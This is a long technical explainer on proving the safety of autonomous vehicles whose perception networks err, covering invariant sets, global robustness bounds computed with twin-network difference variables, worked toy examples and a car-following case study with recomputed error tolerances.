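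In their 2025 proposal *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, Xu, Ganguli and colleagues generalise the lesson that a stable system can still be unsafe. They argue for measuring how far the components' imperfections can together drive the system, instead of requiring each component to be perfect. They use two measures, both over a fixed number of periods. The first, trajectory deviation, is the greatest distance between the actual path and the path the system would take with perfect components. The second is the greatest diameter of any reachable set, meaning the greatest distance between two states the system could be in at the same moment. For perception errors, they compute the reachable sets with the recursion above, apart from the disturbance term.

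These measures are useful for comparing designs. On a simulated racing car, three networks estimated the track's width and the car's sideways position and heading, and the researchers calculated how strongly an error in each estimate would affect the car's motion. Using large networks for width and position produced the smallest deviations. A large network for width with small ones for position and heading did better than a small one for width with large ones for the other two, despite needing less computation.

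The measures are weaker as proofs of safety. A reachable set can be tiny and lie entirely off the road, and a deviation that is harmless on an empty runway may be fatal next to a wall. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the acceptable limit depends on the surroundings and propose setting it with a simulated model of the environment.

### How large an error can the motor tolerate?

The 2021 study also varied controller 1's error bound, η, from 0.02 to 0.15. The motor was provably safe for η up to 0.05 but not for 0.1 or more. Wang and colleagues suggest that results like this can help in choosing a perception network, but this one is little help in judging the controller. With an estimate of 0.45 and an η of 0.1, the true state might already be 0.55. The starting set extends outside the safe box before the controller acts, so no controller could pass the test.

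An invariant set gives a much more useful answer. Under controller 1, the current after one period is

i[k+1] ≈ −0.052ω[k] + 0.862i[k] + (at most 0.151η from the estimation error) + (at most 0.001 from the disturbance).

The worst state in the safe box is a speed of −0.5 with a current of 0.5, which leads to a current of 0.457 before errors and disturbances are added. The current therefore stays within 0.5 as long as 0.151η is at most 0.042, which allows an η of 0.28. The speed stays further from its limit. So controller 1 keeps the motor in the safe box at every sampling instant, even with an error more than five times as large as the forward test allowed.

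The two answers differ because the forward test uses only the current estimate. With η = 0.28, an estimate of 0.45 can't show that the motor is inside the box. The invariant set shows it by induction, since the motor started inside the box, for example at rest, and each period has kept it there.

If the motor always starts at rest, controller 1 tolerates an even larger estimation error. A constant error of η in both variables eventually shifts the current by about 1.05η, and the disturbances add at most 0.009. The smallest invariant set therefore fits inside the safe box for η up to about 0.47. An error tolerance should be stated together with the starting states it covers.

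A single number also leaves out the trade-off between the variables. Controller 1 reacts almost twice as strongly to the estimated current as to the estimated speed. The whole box would stay invariant with current errors of up to 0.43 if the speed estimate were perfect, or with speed errors of up to 0.82 if the current estimate were perfect. *Computation of safe disturbance sets using implicit RPI sets* (Mulagaleti, Bemporad and Zanon, 2023) automates this kind of search for linear systems. Given the limits on the system's outputs, its program looks for a set of disturbances that lets the outputs fill as much of the permitted region as possible without leaving it. A designer could use the result to decide which quantity to estimate with the better network.

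### From the error tolerance back to the pixels

The four steps start with δ and determine whether the vehicle is safe. Designers often want to work backward and find how large a perturbation the vehicle can withstand. In 2021, Wang and colleagues split this into two problems. They first find the error tolerance from the controller and the equations of motion, then find the largest δ that keeps the network's error within that tolerance.

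The second problem is harder because many different images may give the same output, so one can't simply run the network backwards. Wang and colleagues suggest bisection, which they call a naive approach. One guesses a δ, computes the resulting error, and halves the interval of candidates according to whether the error was too large.

In the one-dimensional car example, the error tolerance was 1.8 m. A nominal error of 0.3 m leaves 1.5 m for ε. Suppose the camera has a single pixel with brightness y between 0 and 1, and the "network" estimates the gap as 10y² metres. The worst deviation is then 10(2δ − δ²) metres. A δ of 0.5 gives 7.5 m, which is too large. Repeated halving gives 4.4 m at 0.25, 2.3 m at 0.125 and 1.2 m at 0.0625, which fits. The next guess, 0.094, gives 1.8 m, which is above the 1.5 m limit. The search settles at about 0.078, so the car can withstand a brightness error of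 about 8% of the scale.

For a real network there is no such formula, and each guess requires a separate computation of ε over the whole domain. Ten guesses narrow δ to an interval about a thousandth as wide as the original. If the computed ε is an over-approximation, the search ends at a smaller δ than the vehicle could withstand, but that δ is still safe. Stopping the program early is also safe, provided it returns a δ that passed.

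The people training the network can also use the controller analysis to set a target before they begin, based on how much error the vehicle tolerates. They can then reject a network whose ε is too large without simulating any drives.

### The price of assuming the worst image everywhere

Replacing the network with e discards the information about which images cause large errors. The analysis must therefore allow for the largest error over the whole domain in every state and every period, with whichever sign is most harmful. For example, the largest error might be half a metre and occur on an image of a car 80 m ahead, where it hardly matters, but the proof must still allow for it when the gap is 5 m. The Minkowski sum has this effect because it combines every state with every error. Error bounds that vary with the state would make the analysis less conservative.

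A case study by Lin and colleagues shows how much rare errors can matter. An aircraft taxis along a runway at 5 m/s, and a network estimates its sideways position and heading from images from a camera on the wing. The aircraft must stay within 10 m of the centreline for 20 seconds. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated test images, then asked how wide a range of errors the controller could tolerate if the worst error in that range could occur at every instant.

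The aircraft was provably safe with bounds that covered 99.68% of the observed errors. With bounds that covered 99.7%, the same controller could leave the runway. The difference came from the few largest errors, each of which the network may make only on occasional frames and never for 20 seconds straight. Lin and colleagues found better controller gains that kept the aircraft safe at 99.7%. They could search for these gains because each analysis took at most two seconds.

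Describing the errors statistically avoids much of this pessimism. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, model missed detections as a random process that switches on and off, and the remaining error as random noise. They then derive conditions under which an adaptive cruise control is stable despite these errors. Such a model fits a camera in ordinary use but not an attacker, who can choose the error at each moment.

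An older experiment by a separate group shows how large that difference can be. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) simulated a small neural network balancing a pole on a cart in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*. They disturbed the measured angle of the pole by up to 0.07°. In a million steps of random disturbances, the pole never moved more than about 0.07° from upright. A disturbance of the same size, designed to excite the system's resonance, moved it by 0.44°, about six times as far. Random simulation alone would have underestimated the worst case. Assuming badly timed errors in every period is therefore more reasonable than it sounds for a vehicle that may face an attacker.

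The same work was an early attempt to combine network certificates with an invariant set. Its program starts with a guessed range for the network's input and uses a network verifier to bound the output over that range. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate the range of inputs that this output could produce. If the new range fits inside the guessed one, the input can never leave the guessed range. If not, the program enlarges the guess and tries again. For one limit on the pole's angle, this method certified disturbances 5.3 times as large as those certified by a standard method that used only the network's maximum sensitivity.

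The three researchers attribute the gain to the verifier, which gives a much tighter description of how the network's output depends on its input than a single sensitivity figure can. Their program can work out which range of inputs to verify because the network's input is a short list of measurements that the equations of motion can predict. For a network that reads images, the same approach would need a trustworthy model of what the camera sees from every state. Decoupling needs no such model, but its bound must cover the whole input domain.

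## How is the worst-case output deviation computed over the whole input domain?

The decoupling argument needs one number, ε, that holds for every pair of images in X whose pixels differ by at most δ. In principle, an optimiser can find it by running the network twice. Two copies with the same weights receive two inputs, v and v̂, and the optimiser picks the pair that drives the outputs furthest apart:

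maximise F(v̂) − F(v), where v and v̂ are in X and ‖v̂ − v‖∞ ≤ δ.

The maximum is ε. The optimiser doesn't also have to look for the most negative difference, because swapping the two inputs only changes the sign. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proposed this formulation in *Reluplex* (2017), and Wang and colleagues started from it in 2022. Solving the problem exactly takes far too long for all but very small networks, so most of the 2022 paper is about approximating the maximum with an upper bound.

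### What the exact answer costs

In the formulas below, y is the sum arriving at a neuron and x = max(0, y) is the neuron's output, as in the 2022 paper. They no longer stand for an image and a vehicle's state. A hat marks the same quantities in the second copy of the network. The mixed-integer program applies the four constraints from the first section to each neuron twice, once for y and x and once for ŷ and x̂. Each copy needs its own yes/no variable because the perturbation may leave the neuron on in one copy and off in the other. A network with n ReLU neurons therefore has 2n yes/no variables and 4ⁿ combinations of their values, and fixing any one combination leaves a linear program. The toy network from the runtime check, with three ReLU neurons, has 64 combinations, and a network with 64 such neurons has about 3 × 10³⁸.

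The toy network is small enough to solve by hand. Its hidden neurons are h₁ = max(0, a + 0.5b) and h₂ = max(0, b − 0.5a), and its output is max(0, h₁ − h₂). The inputs a and b now range over the whole domain from −1 to 1, with δ = 0.1. Where all three neurons are on, the output is 1.5a − 0.5b, so raising a by 0.1 and lowering b by 0.1 changes it by 0.2. Where only h₂ is off, the output is a + 0.5b and changes by at most 0.15. Everywhere else the output is zero. Because the output is continuous, it also can't change by more than 0.2 between two inputs that are within δ of each other but on opposite sides of a boundary between these regions. The exact worst-case deviation is therefore ±0.2.

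Practical solvers avoid trying every combination. Branch and bound discards many at once, and Reluplex postpones the choice between a neuron's on and off cases. It lets a neuron's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, corrects the mismatch, and splits the neuron into the two cases only occasionally. Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, used it to prove properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons. But the worst-case running time is still exponential, and they note that a straightforward encoding takes exponential time in practice too.

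Global robustness is even harder to compute, partly because it needs a second copy of the network and partly because it covers a larger input region. In a small region around one image, most neurons stay on or stay off and need no yes/no variable. Over a larger region, more of them can switch. Fukuda and colleagues counted the undecided neurons in two copies of a digit classifier, which had 2,068 neurons in total. On average, 17 were undecided when an eighth of the pixels could vary, and 406 when all the pixels could.

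A better solver can't remove this difficulty in general. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. In the toy network it is 2, and ε is 2δ. For any ReLU network, ε is the Lipschitz constant times δ when δ is very small and X includes the place where the output is steepest. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), computing this constant is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer. With two hidden layers, approximating it to within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

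Unless P = NP, therefore, no fast program can guarantee a bound on ε within, say, ten times the true value for every network. It may still give much tighter bounds on the networks people actually train, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### Following the difference instead of the two outputs

Applying a fast approximate method to each copy of the network separately and subtracting the results can overestimate the output deviation. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, in which two copies of a small network receive exactly the same input, so their outputs cannot differ. One hidden neuron may be on or off, so the analysis of each copy adds an error term for it. Subtracting one result from the other gives a difference between −1 and 1, because the subtraction does not account for the two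 error terms belonging to the same neuron with the same input. An analysis that tracks the difference itself gives zero at every step.

Wang and colleagues follow the difference at every hidden neuron. They call their method interleaving twin-network encoding. It adds two variables for each neuron:

Δy = ŷ − y, the difference between the sums arriving at the neuron in the two copies, and

Δx = x̂ − x, the difference between its outputs.

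The two-copy formulation connects the networks only at the input and the output, while the new variables connect them at every layer in between.

Between layers, the differences are easy to follow. If a neuron receives y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5, then Δy = 3Δx₁ − 2Δx₂. The constant cancels and the relation is exactly linear. All the difficulty is in the ReLU, where

Δx = max(0, y + Δy) − max(0, y).

### How much can one ReLU change?

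The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1. If y rises by some amount, the output therefore rises by at least zero and at most that amount. If y falls, the output falls by at most as much. In both cases,

min(0, Δy) ≤ Δx ≤ max(0, Δy).

On a graph with Δy on the horizontal axis and Δx on the vertical axis, the possible pairs fill two wedges that meet at the origin, one to the upper right and one to the lower left. A linear program can't describe this shape, because the midpoint between a point in one wedge and a point in the other may lie in neither. Wang and colleagues enclose both wedges between two straight lines.

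To draw the lines, the program needs a range for Δy. Let l be the lower bound of Δy or 0, whichever is smaller, and u the upper bound or 0, whichever is larger. The top edge of the shape has height 0 at Δy = l and height u at Δy = u. It stays flat up to the origin and then rises, so the straight line between its two ends never passes below it. The bottom edge has height l at Δy = l and height 0 at Δy = u. It rises to the origin and then stays flat, so the line between its ends never passes above it. The equations of the two lines give the bound:

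l(u − Δy)/(u − l) ≤ Δx ≤ u(Δy − l)/(u − l).

For example, if Δy lies between −0.15 and 0.15, the bound is 0.5Δy − 0.075 ≤ Δx ≤ 0.5Δy + 0.075. At Δy = 0 the true Δx is zero, but the lines allow any value within ±0.075. This slack comes from enclosing two wedges at once. If Δy can't be negative, then l = 0 and the bound becomes 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy, a single wedge with no slack. The 2026 tool by Fukuda and colleagues still uses these two lines, and removes the slack where necessary by treating Δy ≤ 0 and Δy ≥ 0 as separate cases.

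The bound holds for every value of y, so the program doesn't depend on which image the camera delivered. Narrowing the input domain X helps mainly by keeping some neurons always on or always off. If a neuron is always on in both copies, Δx equals Δy, and if it is always off, Δx is zero. For any other neuron, the two lines are the same whether X contains only road scenes or every possible picture.

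### From one neuron to the whole network

The two lines turn the whole problem into a linear program, but it covers both copies of the full network, and the slack from every neuron can add up. Wang and colleagues therefore also use short sub-networks and selective refinement, two techniques from their runtime check.

Each sub-network ends in one neuron and is at most W layers deep. Its inputs, and their differences between the two copies, can take any values within the ranges already computed for them.

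Refinement restores the yes/no variables for the r neurons with the largest possible gap between their upper and lower lines. For the difference bound, the gap is u at the right-hand end and −l at the left-hand end, so the program ranks neurons by the larger of the two. The neurons that the perturbation could affect most therefore come first.

The complete algorithm works forward from the input:

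1. Set the range of the inputs to X and the range of their differences to [−δ, δ].
2. Take the next layer. For each of its neurons, build the sub-network that ends in the neuron's incoming sum, and compute the smallest and largest possible values of y and Δy.
3. Use these ranges to draw the lines for the neuron's own ReLU, then compute the smallest and largest values of x and Δx in the same way.
4. Repeat for each layer. The largest magnitude of Δx at the output is the certified bound on ε.

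Each range contains every value that can occur. The next layer's ranges are calculated from these, so they also contain every possible value, and the final bound is sound. The two lines depend only on the range of Δy, but the program also uses the ranges of y and x to find neurons that are always on or always off, and to write the yes/no constraints for refined neurons.

The user now controls the running time by choosing W and r. The number of optimisations grows linearly with the number of neurons, and each one can still take time exponential in the number of refined neurons in its sub-network. Larger values of W and r give a tighter bound but take longer. If W covers the whole network and the program refines every neuron, it solves the exact problem again.

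### The toy network step by step

The exact answer for the toy network is ±0.2, so it is easy to see what each approximation costs.

Suppose the program splits the network after the hidden layer and has no difference variables. It finds that h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1.5 in each copy. When it then analyses the output neuron, it no longer has the constraint that the two copies started from nearly the same input. It therefore allows h₁ = 1.5 and h₂ = 0 in one copy while the other has h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1.5. These values give outputs of 1.5 and 0, so the computed range of the difference is ±1.5, which is 7.5 times too wide.

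Keeping the network whole and relaxing each copy separately is hardly better, because the errors of the two relaxations are independent even though the inputs are linked. For the inputs (0.7, 0.35) and (0.6, 0.35), the true outputs are 0.875 and 0.725. But the linear program allows any point in the triangle that encloses each neuron's ReLU. Setting h₁ to its highest permitted value and h₂ to its lowest in the first copy gives an output of 1.34, and doing the reverse in the second copy gives 0.

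The paper gives a range of −2.85 to 1.5 for this case, 10.9 times as wide as the exact range, but this can't be quite right. The range has to be symmetric because the two copies are interchangeable, and the outputs can't be 2.85 apart because each lies between 0 and 1.44 in the same table. Solving the linear program by hand gives ±1.34, which is 6.7 times as wide as the exact range. The comparison still clearly favours the difference variables.

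With difference variables, splitting the network loosens the bounds much less. Each hidden neuron's incoming sum changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and its output by no more than that. The output neuron therefore receives a difference between −0.3 and 0.3, which is also the final range. This range is too wide because the program lets h₁ rise by 0.15 while h₂ falls by 0.15, even though the first change requires b to rise by 0.1 and the second requires b to fall by 0.1.

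The linear relaxation keeps this connection through b. Write Δy₁ and Δy₂ for the changes in the sums arriving at h₁ and h₂. Both lie within ±0.15, so the two lines give

change in h₁ ≤ 0.5Δy₁ + 0.075 and change in h₂ ≥ 0.5Δy₂ − 0.075.

The difference arriving at the output neuron is therefore at most 0.5(Δy₁ − Δy₂) + 0.15. In terms of the inputs, Δy₁ − Δy₂ = 1.5Δa − 0.5Δb, which is at most 0.2, so the arriving difference is at most 0.25. Drawing the output neuron's lines for the range ±0.3 then gives a final difference of at most 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.275.

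| Method | Range of the output difference | Width compared with the exact range |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | ±0.2 | 1 |
| Separate copies, split after the hidden layer | ±1.5 | 7.5 |
| Separate copies, linear relaxation | −2.85 to 1.5 in the paper, ±1.34 by hand | 10.9 in the paper, 6.7 by hand |
| Difference variables, split after the hidden layer | ±0.3 | 1.5 |
| Difference variables, linear relaxation | ±0.275 | 1.38 |

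The complete algorithm does slightly better than the last row, with a result of ±0.25. Using a window of two layers, it first finds that the difference arriving at the output neuron is within ±0.25, then draws the lines for that range instead of ±0.3.

Refinement can close the remaining gap, but only if it picks the right neuron. Restoring the yes/no variables of h₁ lowers the bound to exactly 0.2, while restoring those of h₂ leaves it at 0.25. The difference score is 0.15 for both neurons, so it doesn't show which one to refine. It measures how loose the lines are at a neuron, but not how much that looseness affects the output bound.

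### Tests against the exact answer

Wang and colleagues first tested the algorithm on five small networks that predict the fuel consumption of cars from the Auto MPG data set. Each has two fully connected hidden layers, with 8 to 64 neurons in total. The perturbation bound was 0.001, the window was two layers, and the program refined half of the neurons. The tests ran on a four-core computer with 16 GB of memory.

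| Hidden neurons | Time, Reluplex | Time, exact MILP | Time, new method | Exact ε | Certified bound | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 | 13% |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 | 37% |
| 16 | 8 hours | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 | 32% |
| 32 | over 24 hours | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 | 40% |
| 64 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 50 s | unknown | 0.0731 | unknown |

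The exact methods' running time grows exponentially, and the effect is visible even in small networks. Going from 12 to 16 neurons increased Reluplex's time about 220-fold, and going from 16 to 32 increased the exact MILP's time about 90-fold. At 64 neurons, neither exact method finished within a day. For the smallest three networks, the exact MILP was faster than the new method, so there is no reason to approximate at that size.

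An overestimate of 13% to 40% is modest, and a safety proof may still succeed if the controller can tolerate the overestimated deviation. But these networks are shallow and half of their neurons were refined, a large share, so the overestimate could be larger for deeper networks with less refinement.

The experiments also omit a comparison with a crude bound that takes only a few multiplications. For each layer, one adds up the absolute weights arriving at each neuron and takes the largest total, then multiplies the largest totals from all layers together and by δ. On the toy network this gives 1.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, the same as splitting with difference variables. This bound also gives a sound and deterministic guarantee over the entire input domain, although Wang and colleagues describe their method as the first over-approximation to do so. The crude bound assumes that every neuron is on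 and that all changes reinforce one another, so it usually loosens quickly with depth. A comparison would still have shown how much the hours of optimisation improve the bound on the larger networks.

### Attacks as a lower limit

For larger networks there is no exact value to compare with, so Wang and colleagues looked for the largest deviation they could produce. They attacked each image in the data set with projected gradient descent, which calculates how each pixel should change to increase the deviation and takes a small step in that direction. If a pixel is then more than δ from its original value, the method moves it back to that limit. It repeats these steps many times. The result is the largest deviation found over the whole data set.

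This number is a lower bound on ε because each attack produces two actual inputs. If both lie in X, are at most δ apart and give outputs that differ by 0.3, then ε is at least 0.3. The true value may be larger because the attack may stop at a pair that no small step improves, even though another pair has a larger output difference, or because the worst image may not be in the data set.

The toy network has both problems. If the data set contains only the input (0, 0), even a perfect attack finds no more than 0.125, because the deviation of 0.2 occurs elsewhere. If the attack starts from (−0.5, 0.5), the output is zero throughout the neighbourhood, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to move in.

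Wang and colleagues reject earlier methods that certify local robustness around every image in a data set and take the worst result, because these don't solve the second problem. They also reject random sampling of inputs, because it gives only a probability. Another approach divides the domain into regions and certifies each one, but a network with many inputs may need an extremely large number of regions.

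They tested three convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits, using the attack as a lower limit. The perturbation bound was 2/255 per pixel, the window was three layers, and the program refined 30 neurons in each layer. The table gives results for two of the ten outputs, and the other eight were similar. Its neuron counts come from the paper's results table, while the paper's text gives a range of 1,472 to 7,176.

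| Hidden neurons | Convolutional layers | Time | Largest deviation found by attack | Certified bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,416 | 1 | 4.8 hours | 0.347 and 0.300 | 0.578 and 0.572 | 1.7 and 1.9 |
| 3,872 | 2 | 3.3 hours | 0.453 and 0.420 | 0.874 and 0.723 | 1.9 and 1.7 |
| 5,824 | 3 | 3.5 hours | 0.519 and 0.407 | 1.521 and 1.175 | 2.9 and 2.9 |

This method handled more than 5,000 neurons in under five hours, while the exact methods handled fewer than 64 in a day. The smallest of the three networks took the longest per neuron, about 12 seconds compared with about 2 for the largest. The paper doesn't explain why, but a likely reason is that a neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, which keeps its sub-network small, whereas a fully connected neuron depends on the whole layer.

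The ratios are harder to judge than the 13% to 40% on the small networks. A ratio of 2.9 means the certified bound is at most 2.9 times the true ε. Part of the gap may arise because the attack starts only from real digits, while the certified bound also covers images that look nothing like a digit.

On the 64-neuron network, the attack found a deviation of 0.0452, and the certified bound was 0.0731. If that bound overestimates by 13% to 40%, as on the four smaller networks, the true ε is between about 0.052 and 0.065, and the attack missed roughly 13% to 30% of it. Nobody has checked whether the same holds for the digit networks, though the ratio rises with the number of layers, as one would expect if slack builds up from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues later narrowed the gap with a successor that runs on graphics processors.

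Attacks are also worth running before certification because they take much less time. Suppose a controller uses the first output of the largest digit network and tolerates a deviation of 0.4. The attack has already found a deviation of 0.519, so no sound method can certify this network for that controller, and the engineers can skip the 3.5-hour certification. If the controller tolerates 1.6, the certified bound of 1.521 is enough. If it tolerates 1.0, the worst-case deviation could be above or below that limit, and the engineers have to try a larger window, more refined neurons or a different network.

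## How does the whole proof run for a car that follows another?

Wang and colleagues also applied the difference variables to a complete control loop in the 2022 paper that introduced them. They trained a perception network for a simulated car, certified a bound on its output deviation over the whole input domain, and used that bound to prove that the car keeps a safe gap and speed. The group had posed this problem for an unlimited time horizon a year earlier but had not solved it.

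### The car and its controller

The example runs in Webots, a robot simulator. The car follows a lead car and films it with a 24 × 48 pixel colour camera, so each image consists of 3,456 numbers. A network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers, trained on 100,000 images, estimates the gap between the cars from each image. The controller also uses the car's own speed, which the analysis assumes is known exactly.

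The following car is safe while its gap to the lead car stays between 0.5 and 1.9 and its own speed stays between 0.1 and 0.7. The lead car varies its speed at random between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper gives no units, but if they are metres and seconds, both cars move slower than walking pace.

The equations are simpler if every quantity is measured from the middle of its range. Let g be the gap minus 1.2, s the car's speed minus 0.4, and v the lead car's speed minus 0.4. The safe set is then |g| ≤ 0.7 and |s| ≤ 0.3, and v lies within ±0.2. With a control period of 0.1 seconds, the model of the car is

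g[k+1] = g[k] − 0.1s[k] − 0.005u[k] + 0.1v[k] + w_d
s[k+1] = s[k] + 0.1u[k] + w_v

where u is the commanded acceleration, and w_d and w_v allow for the difference between these equations and the simulated car. The controller computes

u[k] = 0.3617(g[k] + e[k]) − 0.8582s[k]

where e is the network's estimation error. For example, if the network estimates a gap of 1.5 while the car drives at 0.4, the controller commands an acceleration of 0.3617 × 0.3 = 0.109, and the car is 0.011 faster one period later.

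Wang and colleagues print the first equation with a coefficient of 1 on the lead car's speed instead of 0.1. This must be a misprint, because a lead car that drives 0.2 faster than average for a tenth of a second gains 0.02, not 0.2. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*, used a similar cruise-control model from the same group and multiplied the speed difference by the 0.1-second period. The sign in Wang and colleagues' equation is also reversed, but this makes no difference because the lead car's speed range is symmetric about 0.4.

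### Adding up the estimation error

For perturbations of at most δ = 2/255 per pixel, the program described in the previous section certified that the network's output changes by at most ε = 0.0568.

For the nominal error, Wang and colleagues took the largest error the network made on any image in the data set, which was 0.0730. The total error bound is therefore

η = 0.0730 + 0.0568 = 0.1298,

or about 9% of the permitted range of gaps. More than half of it is error that the network makes without any perturbation.

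Wang and colleagues then report that the car is always safe as long as the estimation error stays within ±0.14. Since 0.1298 is less than 0.14, they conclude that the car is safe with this network. They cite the method of Huang and colleagues for the 0.14 but don't show the calculation, though readers can repeat it from the published numbers.

### Recomputing the error tolerance

Inserting the controller into the model gives

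g[k+1] = 0.9982g[k] − 0.0957s[k] − 0.0018e[k] + 0.1v[k] + w_d
s[k+1] = 0.0362g[k] + 0.9142s[k] + 0.0362e[k] + w_v.

Suppose the network overestimates the gap by 0.1298 on one image and makes no other errors. The controller commands 0.047 too much acceleration, so one period later the car is 0.0047 too fast and the gap is 0.0002 too small. Putting these two deviations back into the equations gives the next period's deviations, and so on. The effect on the gap grows to 0.0036 after just under two seconds, then shrinks, and changes sign after about seven seconds.

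If the network can err on every image, these effects add up. In the worst case, each past error has the sign that pushes the current gap in the same direction. The largest possible shift is therefore the sum of the absolute values of the deviations that a single error causes over time, which is 0.141 for the gap and 0.075 for the car's speed. The effects of the lead car and the model error add up in the same way.

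| Source | Assumed limit | Contribution to the gap | Contribution to the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead car's speed | ±0.2 | 0.535 | 0.217 |
| Estimation error | ±0.1298 | 0.141 | 0.075 |
| Model error | ±0.0005 (gap), ±0.00003 (speed) | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Total | | 0.690 | 0.298 |
| Allowed | | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The totals are how far the smallest robust invariant set extends on either side of its centre. The set is given by an infinite Minkowski sum. In this case, each term of that sum is itself a sum of line segments, one for each source of disturbance, so the set's extent along either axis is the sum of the segments' extents along that axis.

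The set fits inside the safe set, so the conclusion that the car can be kept safe with this network is correct. But the margin is very small, because the worst case uses 98.6% of the allowed range for the gap and 99.4% of the range for the speed.

The table also confirms the misprint. With a coefficient of 1, the lead car alone would contribute 5.35 to the gap, more than seven times the allowed 0.7, so no invariant set would fit, even with a perfect network.

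To find the error tolerance, one can increase η until one of the totals reaches its limit. Each unit of estimation error adds 1.085 to the gap total and 0.581 to the speed total. The speed reaches its limit first, at

η = (0.3 − 0.217 − 0.006) / 0.581 ≈ 0.133.

This is slightly below the published 0.14. Over-approximation can't explain the difference, because it would make the published tolerance too small. The sums are also exact for this purpose, since the safe set is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. A likely explanation is that the researchers left out the model error, which gives a tolerance of 0.143. They may instead have included the model error but checked only the gap, which gives 0.139. Wang and colleagues repeat the 0.14 figure in their 2023 summary of the work.

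At an estimation error of 0.14, the car in the model can reach a speed of 0.704, just over the limit, so 0.14 isn't a proven tolerance for the system as described. The margin between the error bound and the tolerance shrinks from 0.0102 to 0.0028.

Changes in the lead car's speed use up most of the allowed range. If that speed varied only between 0.25 and 0.55, the tolerance would rise from 0.133 to about 0.226, and the same controller could work with a much less accurate network. A tolerance therefore depends on assumptions about other traffic as well as on the car itself.

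### Turning an infinite sum into a set one can check

Because a program can't add infinitely many terms, the method of Huang and colleagues adds the first few and enlarges the result slightly to make up for the rest. *Polyhedral Control Design* (2024), a survey of such methods, gives the amount of enlargement needed. Let V be the set of all changes that errors and disturbances can cause in one period. If the effect of these changes N periods later fits inside a copy of V scaled by a factor α < 1, then adding the first N terms and multiplying the result by 1/(1 − α) gives an invariant set.

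In this example, 146 periods are enough to bring α below 0.002. The enlarged set extends at most 0.692 in the gap and 0.299 in the speed, so it still fits inside the safe set. It is invariant and has a finite description, so an engineer can store and check it.

The calculation covers only the moments when the camera takes an image. Between two images, the car's acceleration is constant, so its speed changes linearly and stays in the safe range if it is there at both images. The gap follows a slight curve, but if the lead car holds its speed between the images, the curve deviates from a straight line by less than 0.001, which is within the margin of almost 0.01 that the set leaves.

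### Where the car may start

The "always safe" guarantee can't hold for every starting state in the safe set. Suppose the car starts with a gap of 0.5 and a speed of 0.7. Both values are allowed, but the lead car can't drive faster than 0.6. One period later the gap is about 0.493 at best, even though the controller is already braking and the network has made no error.

A starting state near the middle can also be unsafe. If the car starts at a gap of 1.2 and a speed of 0.7, the lead car immediately slows to 0.2, and the network keeps overestimating the gap by 0.1298, the gap shrinks to an unsafe 0.49 in just under four seconds. With a perfect estimate, the gap would stay above 0.58 and the run would be safe.

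The guarantee holds for starting states inside an invariant set. The simplest starting state is a gap of 1.2 and a speed of 0.4, the centre of the smallest invariant set. To allow as many starting states as possible, engineers can compute the largest invariant set instead. Wang and Axehill show that it contains exactly those states from which no allowed sequence of disturbances leads out of the safe set. One way to compute it is to start with the whole safe set, remove every state that could leave within one period, then every state that could leave within two, and so on until no more states need to be removed.

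Their result also shows that when the estimation error exceeds the tolerance, no invariant set fits inside the safe set, so from every starting state some sequence of errors and disturbances eventually takes the car out of the safe set. At an estimation error of 0.14, this can happen even to a car that starts at the ideal gap and speed.

### Which inputs are proved and which are measured

The proof combines a computed bound with several numbers that nobody proved.

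| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Output deviation ε | 0.0568 | proved for all pairs of images in the input domain |
| Perturbation bound δ | 2/255 per pixel | assumed |
| Input domain X | a lower and an upper limit for each pixel | apparently taken from the simulated images |
| Nominal error | 0.0730 | largest error in the data set |
| Error in the car's own speed | 0 | assumed |
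| Lead car's speed | 0.2 to 0.6 | set in the simulator |
| Model error | 0.0005 and 0.00003 | measured in simulation |

Given these inputs, the last step is a mathematical proof that the error bound keeps the car safe. How much the other entries matter depends on how wrong they can be before the proof fails.

If the nominal error reached 0.076 on some clean image, only 4% above the recorded maximum of 0.073, the total error bound would exceed the tolerance of 0.133. Wang and colleagues describe the 0.073 as the worst case "among the dataset", which may well include the images used to train the network. Networks usually do better on those than on new images, so a slightly larger error on the road would not be surprising.

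The model error could be about a quarter larger before the proof fails. The proof is much more sensitive to its assumption about the car's own speed. The controller reacts more than twice as strongly to the speed as to the gap, so an error of 0.0012 in the measured speed would use up the remaining margin. That is about 0.3% of the average speed, and an ordinary speed sensor could easily be off by more. These limits apply to each input separately, and if several are slightly wrong at once, the limit for each is smaller.

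The input domain allows any combination of pixel values between two limiting images. If a pixel in a real image falls outside its limits, for instance because the lead car is an unusual colour or the sun is low, the certified ε no longer applies.

A perturbation can also push a pixel past its limit if the clean image was already close to it. The definition of global robustness requires both images to lie in X, so the limits should be wider than the range of clean images by δ on each side. Wang and colleagues included this margin in their 2021 problem statement, but they don't say whether the limits in the 2022 example include it.

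### Attacking the car in simulation

Wang and colleagues also ran the network in the simulated car and attacked its images with the fast gradient sign method. For each pixel, this method calculates whether raising or lowering its value would increase the error, then changes the pixel by the full δ in that direction. They simulated more than 1,000 minutes of driving, or over 600,000 control periods.

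| Perturbation bound | Estimation error | Unsafe states |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | never above 0.14 | none |
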